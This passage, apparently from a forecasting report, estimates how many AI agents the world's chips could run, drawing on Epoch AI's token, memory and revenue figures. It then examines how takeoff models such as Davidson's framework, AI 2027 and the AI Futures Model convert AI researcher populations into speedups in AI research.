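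Each count in the table is Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens per day divided by the rate in that row. The counts in the last three rows are this report's calculations, and the two rows from Ord use his costs without the possible correction.

| Basis | Tokens per hour of human work | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 30,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's hour-long tasks, low end | 100,000 | 24 million |
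| GPT-5 on METR's hour-long tasks, high end | 1 million | 2.4 million |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks, from Ord's costs | 1.3 million | 1.8 million |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 5 million tokens per attempt | 1.9 million | 1.3 million |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, from Ord's costs | 12 million | 200,000 |

None of these rates accounts for failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average for each finished task, which doubles the tokens, and someone has to check which attempts failed.

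The token counts published in 2026 are larger still, but most come without an estimate of how long the same work would take a person. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that agents on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, averaged 27.2 million tokens per run, with some runs far above that. At 340,000 tokens per hour of human work, the average run would have to replace 80 hours of work for the estimate of 7 million digital workers to hold (own calculation). The review gives no human times for these runs, so they could have used more or fewer tokens per hour of human work than GPT-5 did. It also describes work by Wu, Anderson and Guha, who gave five models equally difficult problems in four programming languages. In less familiar languages, the models wasted tokens on code that repeatedly failed to compile. A token rate measured on one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide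 to another.

Companies' own token use shows the same gap. Epoch AI estimates that Meta uses about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, and that some Apple engineers use up to 5 million, based on their spending limits. If Meta's tokens save each employee an hour a day, Meta uses 1 million tokens per human hour saved, the top of Epoch AI's 2025 range; if they save 15 minutes, the figure is 4 million (own calculation).

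Large totals can also mislead because agents keep rereading the same text. More than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from stored prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026). If SWE-Marathon's total includes stored tokens and the same share applies, each run would have processed only about 4 million new ones. Rereading stored text requires little computation, but the text still takes up memory.

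### Short chats and long jobs

Memory use is another problem for the estimate of 7 million digital workers. The traffic estimate is for chips answering chat messages, but METR's tasks are long jobs, in which agents process longer texts that take up more memory and slow the chips down. The utilisation range of 5% to 30% may allow for some of this slowdown.

Epoch AI has since modelled how longer inputs reduce token output. It calculated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran the open model Kimi K2.6, and adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, about the average for coding agents, they produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 they produce 500 million.

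If OpenAI's fleet slowed in the same proportions, the 7 million digital workers would fall to 2.1 million at the coding-agent length and 175,000 at the longest length. Combining the coding-agent length with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's token rate gives about 385,000 workers, just below Epoch AI's interval (own calculation). Li and Bye's later count for Epoch AI starts from memory instead.

OpenAI's stock of chips had grown to about 1.7 million H100e by the end of 2025, which alone would raise the median estimate to 11 million digital workers if the share of chips running models stayed at 44% (own calculation). The tasks GPT-5 could do in 2025 have also become much cheaper, so the number of digital workers for those tasks has almost certainly risen. But Epoch AI's definition covers whatever AI can currently do, which now includes longer jobs. Evidence from late 2025 suggests that, on those jobs, each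 hour of human work takes several times as many tokens as Epoch AI assumed in its estimate of 7 million.

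## Epoch AI, October 2026: agents from the supply of memory

A year after estimating that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, Epoch AI published an estimate for the whole world. Li and Bye estimated how many AI agents could run on the chips made from memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. The agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if they ran today's most capable models, or as many as 8 billion employees if they ran a cheaper open model.

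The larger stock of chips explains only part of the increase, because the units also differ. A digital worker completes a person's day of work, whereas every hour an agent runs counts as an hour worked, however little it gets done.

### From memory to agents

Li and Bye start from memory because its supply limits how many AI chips anyone can make, as in Dean's forecast. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. These companies could order many more processors, but not much more memory until suppliers expand production.

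The calculation runs as follows:

- Convert the projected memory shipments into a number of GB300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.
- Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once.
- Multiply by 4.2 to turn nonstop running into full-time working weeks.

Dividing the 140 million to 700 million employees by 4.2 gives 33 million to about 170 million frontier-model agents running at once (own calculation). For the open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Li and Bye estimate 1.9 billion agents.

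The open-model count also allows a guess at the number of chips. Li and Bye took the agents per chip from tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. One such test, AA-AgentPerf, replays real coding-agent sessions to find how many a system can serve at the speeds a commercial service needs (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the result as 57.5 agents per GB300. If Li and Bye used that figure, 1.9 billion agents need about 33 million GB300s. The table gives the remaining figures on that assumption, and its first two rows are this report's own calculations.

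| | Frontier models, low | Frontier models, high | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300-equivalents | 33 million | 33 million | 33 million |
| Agents per chip | 1 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Agents running at once | 33 million | 170 million | 1.9 billion |
| Full-time employees with the same hours | 140 million | 700 million | 8 billion |

A forecast of 33 million chips would be cautious. Using reports up to January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips shipped by then had a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold per year. A GB300 has 8 terabytes per second, so 33 million of them would have 264 million terabytes per second. At that growth rate, the total would pass this level about a year after the estimate, well before the end of 2027 (own calculation). Either Li and Bye expect the memory shortage to slow growth, or they assumed more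 chips and fewer agents on each.

The gap between the open model and the frontier models is harder to explain. The same hardware runs 11 to 57 times as many DeepSeek agents as frontier agents, but prices suggest a smaller difference. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI notes that output from Kimi K2.6, another open model, costs $4 per million tokens, while output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. It guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer sells at close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 a little under four times as expensive to run. If the same ratio held between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier models, the chips could run about 500 million frontier agents, three times the top of Li and Bye's range (own calculation).

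The true ratio might be higher, because the most capable models of October 2026 may be larger than GPT-5.5 and their agents may work with longer texts. The price comparison also rests on a guess about margins, but it suggests that the frontier range is not inflated by assuming small models.

The billions of agents that need less memory would be less capable. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, scoring about as well as GPT-5 had in August 2025.

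### What the chips could write

Li and Bye's count leaves out how fast the agents work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, estimates a closely related quantity: how many tokens per second the world's GB200s and GB300s could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had served Kimi K2.6. There were 3.4 million of these chips, and they provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured by arithmetic speed.

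The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Serving a request takes two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and build the KV cache. During decoding, they write the answer one token at a time. For a rack of 72 GB200s and a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI calculates these times:

- Arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request, 1 for prefill and 0.5 for decoding.
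- Reading the parameters takes about 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, however many requests share the rack.
- Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request.

The chips can start the next batch's prefill while they decode the current one, so the time per batch is either the arithmetic time or the memory-reading time, whichever is longer. Up to about 870 simultaneous requests, reading takes longer, and each extra request raises the rack's output because all the requests in a batch share one read of the parameters. Above that number, arithmetic takes longer, and extra requests slow every request without raising the rack's output.

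With some refinements, this method gave a theoretical output of 36 billion tokens per second for all 3.4 million chips. Real systems lose time to communication between chips and to imperfect software. Epoch AI fitted its model to test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed in stages limited by arithmetic, and 30% of peak bandwidth in stages limited by memory. Accounting for these losses lowered the estimate to 20 billion tokens per second.

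Most of the arithmetic behind the 65% efficiency goes on reading the input, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 5% to 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI in 2025. A rack of GB200s writes about 400,000 tokens per second, and at 64 billion FLOP each, those tokens account for under 4% of its 4-bit peak (own calculation). A forecaster who divides the chips' arithmetic by the FLOP needed to write a token would therefore overestimate the output here even at 5% utilisation.

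Epoch AI required each user to get at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing the total token output by 35 gives a number of agents that can be compared with Li and Bye's. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Agents running at once | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
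| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

At 25,000 tokens of input, the usual length for coding agents, the modelled 50 agents per chip is close to the 57.5 that AA-AgentPerf measured on a GB300. The models and the required speeds differ, so the match may be partly luck. Still, two quite different methods put an efficient open model at around 50 agents per chip for ordinary coding work. (The 170 million in the same row matches the top of Li and Bye's frontier range only by coincidence, since it comes from a tenth as many chips running a cheaper model.)

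Longer inputs change the estimated number of agents more than anything else in the table. At 128,000 tokens of input, 33 million chips would run about 140 million Kimi agents, compared with 1.9 billion at the shorter input length (own calculation).

That is probably too pessimistic for real agents. For simplicity, Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens of input from scratch to produce 1,000 tokens of output. An agent partway through a long job normally has most of its text in the KV cache already, so the chips process only the new text. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the cache still takes up memory and the chips still have to read it for every token. Epoch AI describes long requests as more deeply limited by memory, which is true of an agent reusing its cache. But in its single-turn model, arithmetic becomes the limit sooner as the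 input grows, at 130 simultaneous requests per rack for 25,000 tokens of input, compared with 870 for 8,000.

Token counts also help compare an hour of an agent's work with an hour of a human's. An agent writing 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 in an hour. Epoch AI's median of 7 million digital workers implied 340,000 tokens for an hour of human work, which would take the agent nearly three hours. At that rate, Li and Bye's estimate of 140 million to 700 million employees falls to between 52 million and 260 million. At the 1.9 million tokens per hour suggested by METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it falls to between 9 million and 46 million (own calculation). Frontier agents could well run faster than 35 tokens per second, but then fewer would fit on each chip.

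### How many H200s make a GB300

Counting in GB300-equivalents means deciding how many GB300s each other chip equals, which depends on the job. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the index behind Li's estimates of agent capacity. The index accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed.

The table compares the GB300 with Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The first, third and fourth ratios are this report's own calculations.

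| What is compared | H200s equal to one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 2 |
| Li's index | 8 |
| Agents per megawatt on AA-AgentPerf | 24 |
| Agents per chip on AA-AgentPerf | 41 |

An H200 ran only 1.4 agents on AA-AgentPerf, probably partly because DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters fill most of the memory in a server of H200s and leave little for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s can spread one copy of the model over many more chips. A smaller model would presumably narrow the gap. The ratio of 41 therefore applies to one model on two systems and is unsuitable for converting the world's chips.

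Li and Bye convert memory into chips. If they do so by the gigabyte, two H200s count as one GB300, which gives each H200 four times its weight in the index. This hardly affects their total. Epoch AI estimates that about 2 million H200s were ever made, which would count as 1 million GB300s by memory and 250,000 by the index, out of some 33 million (own calculation). For newer chips, the error could run the opposite way. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Li models Nvidia's next platform, the Vera Rubin VR200, at about 2.2 times a GB300. If a VR200 has about as much memory as a GB300, counting gigabytes undercounts it by about half, and many more VR200s will ship by the end of 2027 than H200s ever did.

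The choice of unit matters more for anyone who extends an older estimate. Li estimates that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who multiplied the 2025 number of agents per H100e by the 2026 stock of H100e would therefore get little more than half the right answer (own calculation). The difference comes mostly from Blackwell chips, which provided about 73% of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the arithmetic. Google's latest chip, the TPU v7, provided about another 14% of the agent capacity.

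Li expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and the step to the VR200 is much smaller.

The index describes what the hardware could do with good software, and in Li's test with Kimi K3 a GB300 reached about half of that. If other chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected. The rate would change if older chips, which have more mature software, came closer to their predicted performance than the GB300 did. The shortfall is not a reason to halve the 1.9 billion figure, because Li and Bye took it from serving benchmarks, not modelled speeds.

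### Every chip, from the day it ships

As Li and Bye describe their calculation, they multiply all the chips by the number of agents each can run. This amounts to a research share of 100% for the entire world, which leaves nothing for training new models, running experiments, or the many other things people do with AI chips. When they estimate revenue, they use a share of 20%, which they call conservative. Applying that share to the count would leave about 7 million to 33 million frontier agents (own calculation).

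The number available for AI research at any one company would be far smaller. Dean expected the leading company to have 15% to 20% of the world's chips by the end of 2027 and to use 6% of those for AI researchers. Applying those shares to Li and Bye's frontier range gives between 300,000 and 2 million agents (own calculation), which includes Dean's figure of 600,000 copies. But Dean's copies write 430 tokens per second, and very few agents on a GB300 would be that fast.

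The count also treats a chip as running from the moment it ships. Li and Bye acknowledge that data centre construction and other constraints could delay the hardware. About its shipment data in general, Epoch AI adds that some chips may never go into service and that older ones wear out or lose value.

A delay between shipping chips and switching them on matters a lot when shipments are growing quickly, because most of the stock is new. If the stock grows fourfold per year, it doubles every six months, so a six-month delay would halve the number of agents running at the end of 2027 (own calculation).

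Power is an obvious cause of such a lag. AA-AgentPerf gives about 61,400 DeepSeek agents per megawatt for GB300 systems, so 1.9 billion agents would need 31 gigawatts. The real requirement is probably higher, because this is less than a kilowatt per chip, which looks low for a GB300 (own calculation).

### Is there work for them?

Li and Bye ask this question in their title and don't claim to know the answer. Even at the low end of their range, the agents would work more hours than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. They also ask who would pay. If 20% of the chips served customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion per year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing fivefold per year, faster than that of any company their size in history, and will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if that continues. The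 industry may therefore be building for even faster growth than it has had. Li and Bye see a real possibility that the supply of agents will exceed demand.

Their revenue figures imply a price of $45 per agent-hour if the low revenue is paired with the low agent count, and $18 if the high revenue is paired with the high count. Anthropic spent about $22 per agent-hour on its research agents. At the two implied prices, $1 trillion per year would keep only 2.6 million to 6.3 million agents running, which is 4% to 8% of what the chips could support (own calculation).

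So much spare capacity seems inconsistent with how AI companies behaved in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times, which suggests it had too few chips. Part of the explanation must be that most of the world's chips were doing other work or belonged to other owners. Customer demand is also concentrated in certain hours, whereas Li and Bye assume that agents work evenly around the clock. Still, the paid use implied by revenue should have occupied only a small part of the hardware, so the shortage is some evidence that chips serve fewer paying agents in practice than the estimate allows.

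In May, Epoch AI forecast a "compute crunch", in which demand for large models outgrows the chips available to run them. Token use at Google, and across all providers, had been growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. Current use was still well within capacity. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, of which perhaps 130 million were output, a small fraction of what the Blackwell chips could generate.

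The pressure on supply would come from software engineers, of whom there are about 30 million worldwide. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers used AI every day. If those daily users consumed tokens as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips of late 2025 could supply 6 billion per second at the usual length for coding agents. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would overtake supply in under five months from the higher estimate and in about three years from the lower one (own calculation).

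The two forecasts can differ this much because the May forecast projects demand by extrapolating tokens, while the October one extrapolates revenue. Tokens can grow much faster than revenue if people move to cheaper models, as Epoch AI expected everyday users to do in a shortage.

Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye's post, objected that it assumed current prices, when by his estimate prices were falling 50% every quarter. Five such falls between October 2026 and the end of 2027 would reduce the estimated revenue from $2.6–5.3 trillion to $80–170 billion (own calculation). But that rate applies to a fixed level of ability, and Li and Bye's main estimate is for the newest models. Prices have fallen for better models too. Epoch AI points out that GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch. The revenue estimate at current prices is therefore probably too high, but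 by less than five halvings would suggest. McMullen thought cheaper intelligence would strengthen the case that knowledge work will shift to AI. Another reader, Badri Fyzabadi, called the estimate almost a doomsday prediction for millions of workers and asked about safeguards.

Whether agents take over that much work depends on what they can do, which a count of sessions doesn't measure. Epoch AI tested six of the best models on real tasks from its own work, and published the results in a November 2026 report by Kelly Hong. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capability index. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. An employer with that experience would have little use for a thousand more of the same agents for whole jobs, though it might still give them many smaller tasks.

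If customers don't want the agents, AI companies can use them for AI research instead and get a better model rather than a fee. It's unclear how much millions of extra researchers would help. Aschenbrenner expected even 100 million of them to speed up progress only tenfold.

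## Takeoff models: from researcher numbers to research speed

Takeoff models estimate figures like Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup. They simulate the period in which AI goes from doing a small part of AI research to doing all of it, and most include the number of AI researchers. But that number often affects the result less than the model's rule for how much progress a given number of researchers makes.

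### Three trillion AGIs

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. A task can be automated only if AI can do it and there is enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. In his simulations, a lack of computing power rarely delayed automation.

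That is because of the enormous populations his inputs imply. His best guess is that training an AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 FLOP, and that running one would take 10^16 FLOP per second. In one worked passage he imagines a year in which the world has 10^37 FLOP available. It spends a tenth on training the AGI and another tenth on running AGIs that do research on AI software:

- Computing speed for research: 10^36 FLOP ÷ 31.5 million seconds = 3 × 10^28 FLOP per second.
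- Number of AGIs: 3 × 10^28 ÷ 10^16 = 3 trillion.

The report's summary gives about 10 trillion AGIs for all purposes, which would take roughly a third of that year's computing (own calculation).

These inputs are very hypothetical. If the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 ran at their 16-bit peak for a year, they would do about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Davidson's imagined year has 20 million times as much (own calculation). Better algorithms could account for part of the difference, because he counts in effective compute. In a forum post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls his training figure "pretty large".

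Since training and research get equal shares, Davidson's calculation is the same division as Karnofsky's, with bigger numbers. He assumes a million times as much training compute and 100 times as much compute to run each copy, so he gets 10,000 times as many copies. The result is just as sensitive to the training requirement as Karnofsky's was. With a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, which Davidson also simulates, the 3 trillion copies would shrink to 32 million. With 10^28 FLOP there would be 32,000 (own calculation), about the number of people he thought were already working on the software of leading AI systems. He warns that below 10^28 FLOP there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

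In his model, the lower training requirement shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7, even though there are 100,000 times fewer AGIs at the end. If AGI is easier to train, the gap between AI that does 20% of tasks and AI that does them all is smaller, and companies can close more of it simply by spending more on training.

Davidson suggests that a company could use the surplus computing by training a weaker model and letting it think for longer. In his example, a company's training run is 100 times too small for AGI, but the company has enough computing to run 100 billion AGIs. By giving the weaker model more time to think, it gets the output of 1 billion AGIs. Allowing this tradeoff brings full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario.

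Before full automation, the tasks that people still do limit output, however many AI workers there are. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Adding more AI workers raises output further, but his best guess is that it never exceeds eight times the original level. His general formula puts the gain between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks automated, so at 75% automation the gain is 4 to 64 times.

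### A milestone defined by its population

The *AI 2027* forecasts start from a required number of agents, which is part of how they define a milestone. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses the same definition but counts "human researchers" instead of research engineers. Both measure speed by how quickly agents finish tasks, which may differ from how quickly they write.

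This fixes the number of chips per agent:

H100e per agent = (5% × the company's H100e) ÷ (30 × its engineers)

A hypothetical company with 10 million H100e and 1,000 engineers would be allowed up to 17 H100e per agent. Each agent does the work of 30 top engineers, so the allowance is 0.56 H100e per engineer's worth of work. With 5,000 engineers, it would be 0.11 (own calculation). A company can therefore move further from the milestone by hiring engineers, or closer to it by buying chips, without any change to its AI.

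Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that 5% of 10 million H100e would run 200,000 copies of an AI that can do all of a researcher's job. They count these copies as 50,000 agents, as the scenario does for Agent-3. That works out to 10 H100e per agent, and 50,000 agents would meet the population requirement at a company with up to about 1,700 researchers (own calculation).

The requirement adds little time to the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long it would take to go from AI that codes at human cost and speed to AI that meets the 30-by-30 test, if progress continued at its 2024 pace. Lifland's median is 6.9 months and Jurkovic's is 6, with 80% intervals running from one month to three or four years. Forecasters at the firm FutureSearch estimated 13.5 months. At the 13-fold annual fall in price that Emberson and Roodman measured for a fixed level of ability, making the agents 30 times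 cheaper would take about 16 months (own calculation), which supports the longer estimate.

### From 100-fold coding to fivefold progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland convert these workforces into a progress multiplier. If a company with AI help makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. They leave out gains from buying more chips. They estimate the multiplier at four milestones.

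| Milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, as good as the best human at all of AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best human | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

The story in *AI 2027* is slightly more cautious about the first step and has its superhuman coders speed up progress fourfold.

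To reach the 5-fold speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They then guess how much abundant coding would help in other ways. A company could put all its experiment chips behind one urgent project at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2), and design more informative tests (1.1 to 1.5). Agents that are all copies of one model would share the same blind spots, which could slow research (0.8 to 1). The guesses multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

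The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought that was too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. This is a reason to distrust the 5 as well, and they acknowledge that it points towards a lower value.

The calculation behind the 26 is the most useful one here, because it separates speed from numbers:

- Everyone at the company works 30 times as fast: 7 times the progress.
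- There are also 30 times as many of them: another factor of 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.
- All of them are as good as the company's best researcher: another factor of 2.5.
- They are too alike: a factor of somewhere between 0.28 and 0.95.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that researchers who think 30 times as fast would work only about 7 times as fast, because chips are scarce. Such researchers would have a thirtieth of the computing for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more computing, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. If they had kept the 60%, the same extrapolation would have given about 14, and the final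 multiplier would have been around 50 (own calculation).

The larger workforce contributes only a factor of 3 to the multiplier of 26. If the company ran three times as many researchers instead of 30 times as many, the multiplier would fall to about 12 (own calculation). A tenfold error in the number of copies would therefore change the multiplier by a factor of about two, less than the uncertainty in several of the other steps.

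The estimate of 24 comes from asking five current or former employees of leading AI companies how fast progress would be if everyone at their company had 30 copies working at 30 times the speed. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert overall progress into software progress, then applied the same factor of 2.5 for quality. The agreement between 24 and 26 is less impressive because both estimates use that factor.

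A superintelligent AI researcher meets the same 30-by-30 requirement, so the step from 25 to 250 needs no more researchers. The extra factor of ten comes from better judgement about which experiments to run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call "research taste". They extrapolate from their survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by people at its median. They think AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the top humans do. If so, the quality of the researchers would matter far more than anything in the earlier sections about chips, but a survey of eight people is weak evidence for extending the trend so far beyond the best humans.

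### How labour and experiments combine

The guesses above can be put in a more standard form. Economists use a production function to relate a quantity of output to the quantities of its inputs. For AI research, the inputs are usually labour and the computing used for experiments. A simplified version has two steps:

Effective labour = (number of researchers)^λ

Research speed = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

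The exponent λ, the parallelisation penalty, is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. If λ is 0.4, then 100 times as many researchers supply 100^0.4 ≈ 6.3 times the effective labour.

The second line is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The weight a sets how much computing matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips without limit. If it is below 1, each input eventually limits what the other can add, so adding researchers alone can raise research speed only so far.

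At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. METR (2026) uses this function for a related problem, combining code with everything else a researcher produces. The exponent on code is the share of time researchers spend coding. If they spend half their time coding, 100 times as much code gives 10 times the research output. Kokotajlo and Lifland's step from 100-fold coding to fivefold progress would correspond to a coding share of about 35% (own calculation).

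The next table shows how much the elasticity matters when the stock of experiment chips stays fixed. All the results are this report's own calculations, with λ set to 0.4 and equal weights on labour and compute. The middle column of results uses Davidson's 3 trillion AGIs, which is 100 million times a human workforce of 30,000.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | 100 million times | Unlimited researchers |
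|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 416 | No ceiling |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.5 | 40 | No ceiling |
| 0.87 | 2.4 | 15 | 88 |
| 0.67 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The elasticity hardly matters for a workforce 100 times today's, which would make research between 1.4 and 3.1 times as fast. For 3 trillion AGIs, it matters more than anything else in the calculation, because research could go 1.4 times or 400 times as fast depending on the elasticity. At low elasticities, trillions of researchers speed up research barely more than millions do.

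The elasticity of 0.87 is close to the AI Futures Model's default for combining coding labour with experiment compute. Davidson's formula for tasks done by people and by AI implies 0.67, though he applies it to the tasks, not directly to chips. He also treats experiment compute as a separate limit on software research. For hardware research, the equivalent limit is machines and equipment, and his "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no new equipment would speed up progress about 100 times.

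METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives labour and compute an elasticity of 1, but makes the stricter assumption that no task can substitute for another. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, labour speeds up by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − f), however many AIs are working. Automating half the work gives a factor of 2, compared with Davidson's 2 to 8, and automating 99% gives a factor of 100. Progress in this model depends on shrinking the part that people still do, which a bigger AI workforce doesn't affect.

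### Many researchers or fast ones

Earlier sections often multiplied the number of copies by their speed to estimate how many people they could match. By that measure, 30 researchers at normal speed equal one researcher at 30 times the speed. Takeoff models usually count the one fast researcher as more productive, because that researcher doesn't have to explain the project to colleagues and so avoids the parallelisation penalty, which applies to the number of researchers and not to their speed.

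Davidson ranks the penalty third among the inputs that most affect takeoff speed, behind the training requirement and the gap between partial and full automation. The published guesses for λ are fairly close together. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 3 for 30 times the labour implies a λ of 0.32, and their interval implies 0.12 to 0.53 (own calculation). In the AI Futures Model, effective labour grows roughly as the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is 0.5. Having 100 times the researchers multiplies effective labour by 4.4 if λ is 0.32 and by 10 if λ is 0.5.

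These guesses are based on human organisations. AI researchers might coordinate better, since copies of one model share its knowledge and can read everything that the others write. They might also do worse, since they would tend to have the same ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply a separate penalty for this.

The best hardware arrangement depends on how speed and numbers each affect research. Aschenbrenner's trade replaces 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, which cuts total output to a fifth. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for the effects of speed and numbers, research would still go about a third faster (own calculation).

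Dean considers three ways of arranging 4,000 chips. By the same figures, the middle one, with 300,000 copies, gives 1.4 to 1.5 times as much progress as either extreme, although it produces fewer tokens than the one with the most copies (own calculation). This supports Dean's use of the middle arrangement in his forecast for early 2027, but a slightly different penalty could remove the advantage.

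### The AI Futures Model drops the 30-by-30 test

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced their earlier forecasts with a single model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its new first milestone is the Automated Coder, which only has to match the company's human coding staff rather than multiply it by 30 in two ways. A present-day company with no human coders, running the AI on 5% of its compute, would have to code as fast as human coders could without AI.

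The new definition allows about 900 times as much computing per worker as the old one. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it had 1,000 coders, 5% of its chips would give an Automated Coder 85 H100e for each coder it replaced. At 10% utilisation, that is about eight times Carlsmith's figure for a human brain. Under the old definition, each coder's worth of work would get less than a tenth of an H100e, or about a hundredth of the brain figure (own calculation). A large and inefficient model could therefore meet the new definition but fall far short of the old one.

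The model also converts a workforce into progress differently. It divides coding into many tasks, and once AI can do a task, its efficiency at that task keeps improving. The company allocates its human coders and chips across the tasks. The model combines the results into one amount of coding labour, applies the parallelisation penalty, combines that labour with experiment compute, and multiplies the result by research taste. It doesn't produce a single number of researchers, because the same chips can do more work on some tasks than on others.

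Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also lets the computing needed to run AI vary by task. According to AI Futures Project, GATE otherwise resembles Davidson's model, with many separate research tasks and a training requirement anchored to the brain.

Suppose a researcher spends half their time on tasks that take 10^14 FLOP per second and half on tasks that take 10^16. The harder half then uses 99% of the chips (own calculation). A count of AI researchers based on the easy tasks would be about 50 times too high for the whole job. This is a problem for any estimate that bases the compute needed per researcher on the work AI can already do.

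With Lifland's inputs, switching to the new model moved the forecast for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to smaller speedups from AI before that milestone. The old model effectively assumed that a given speedup in research would speed up software progress forever, although new ideas get harder to find. It also had a coding error. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, a company halfway to the milestone should have had a multiplier of 1.87, but the code gave it 3.06.

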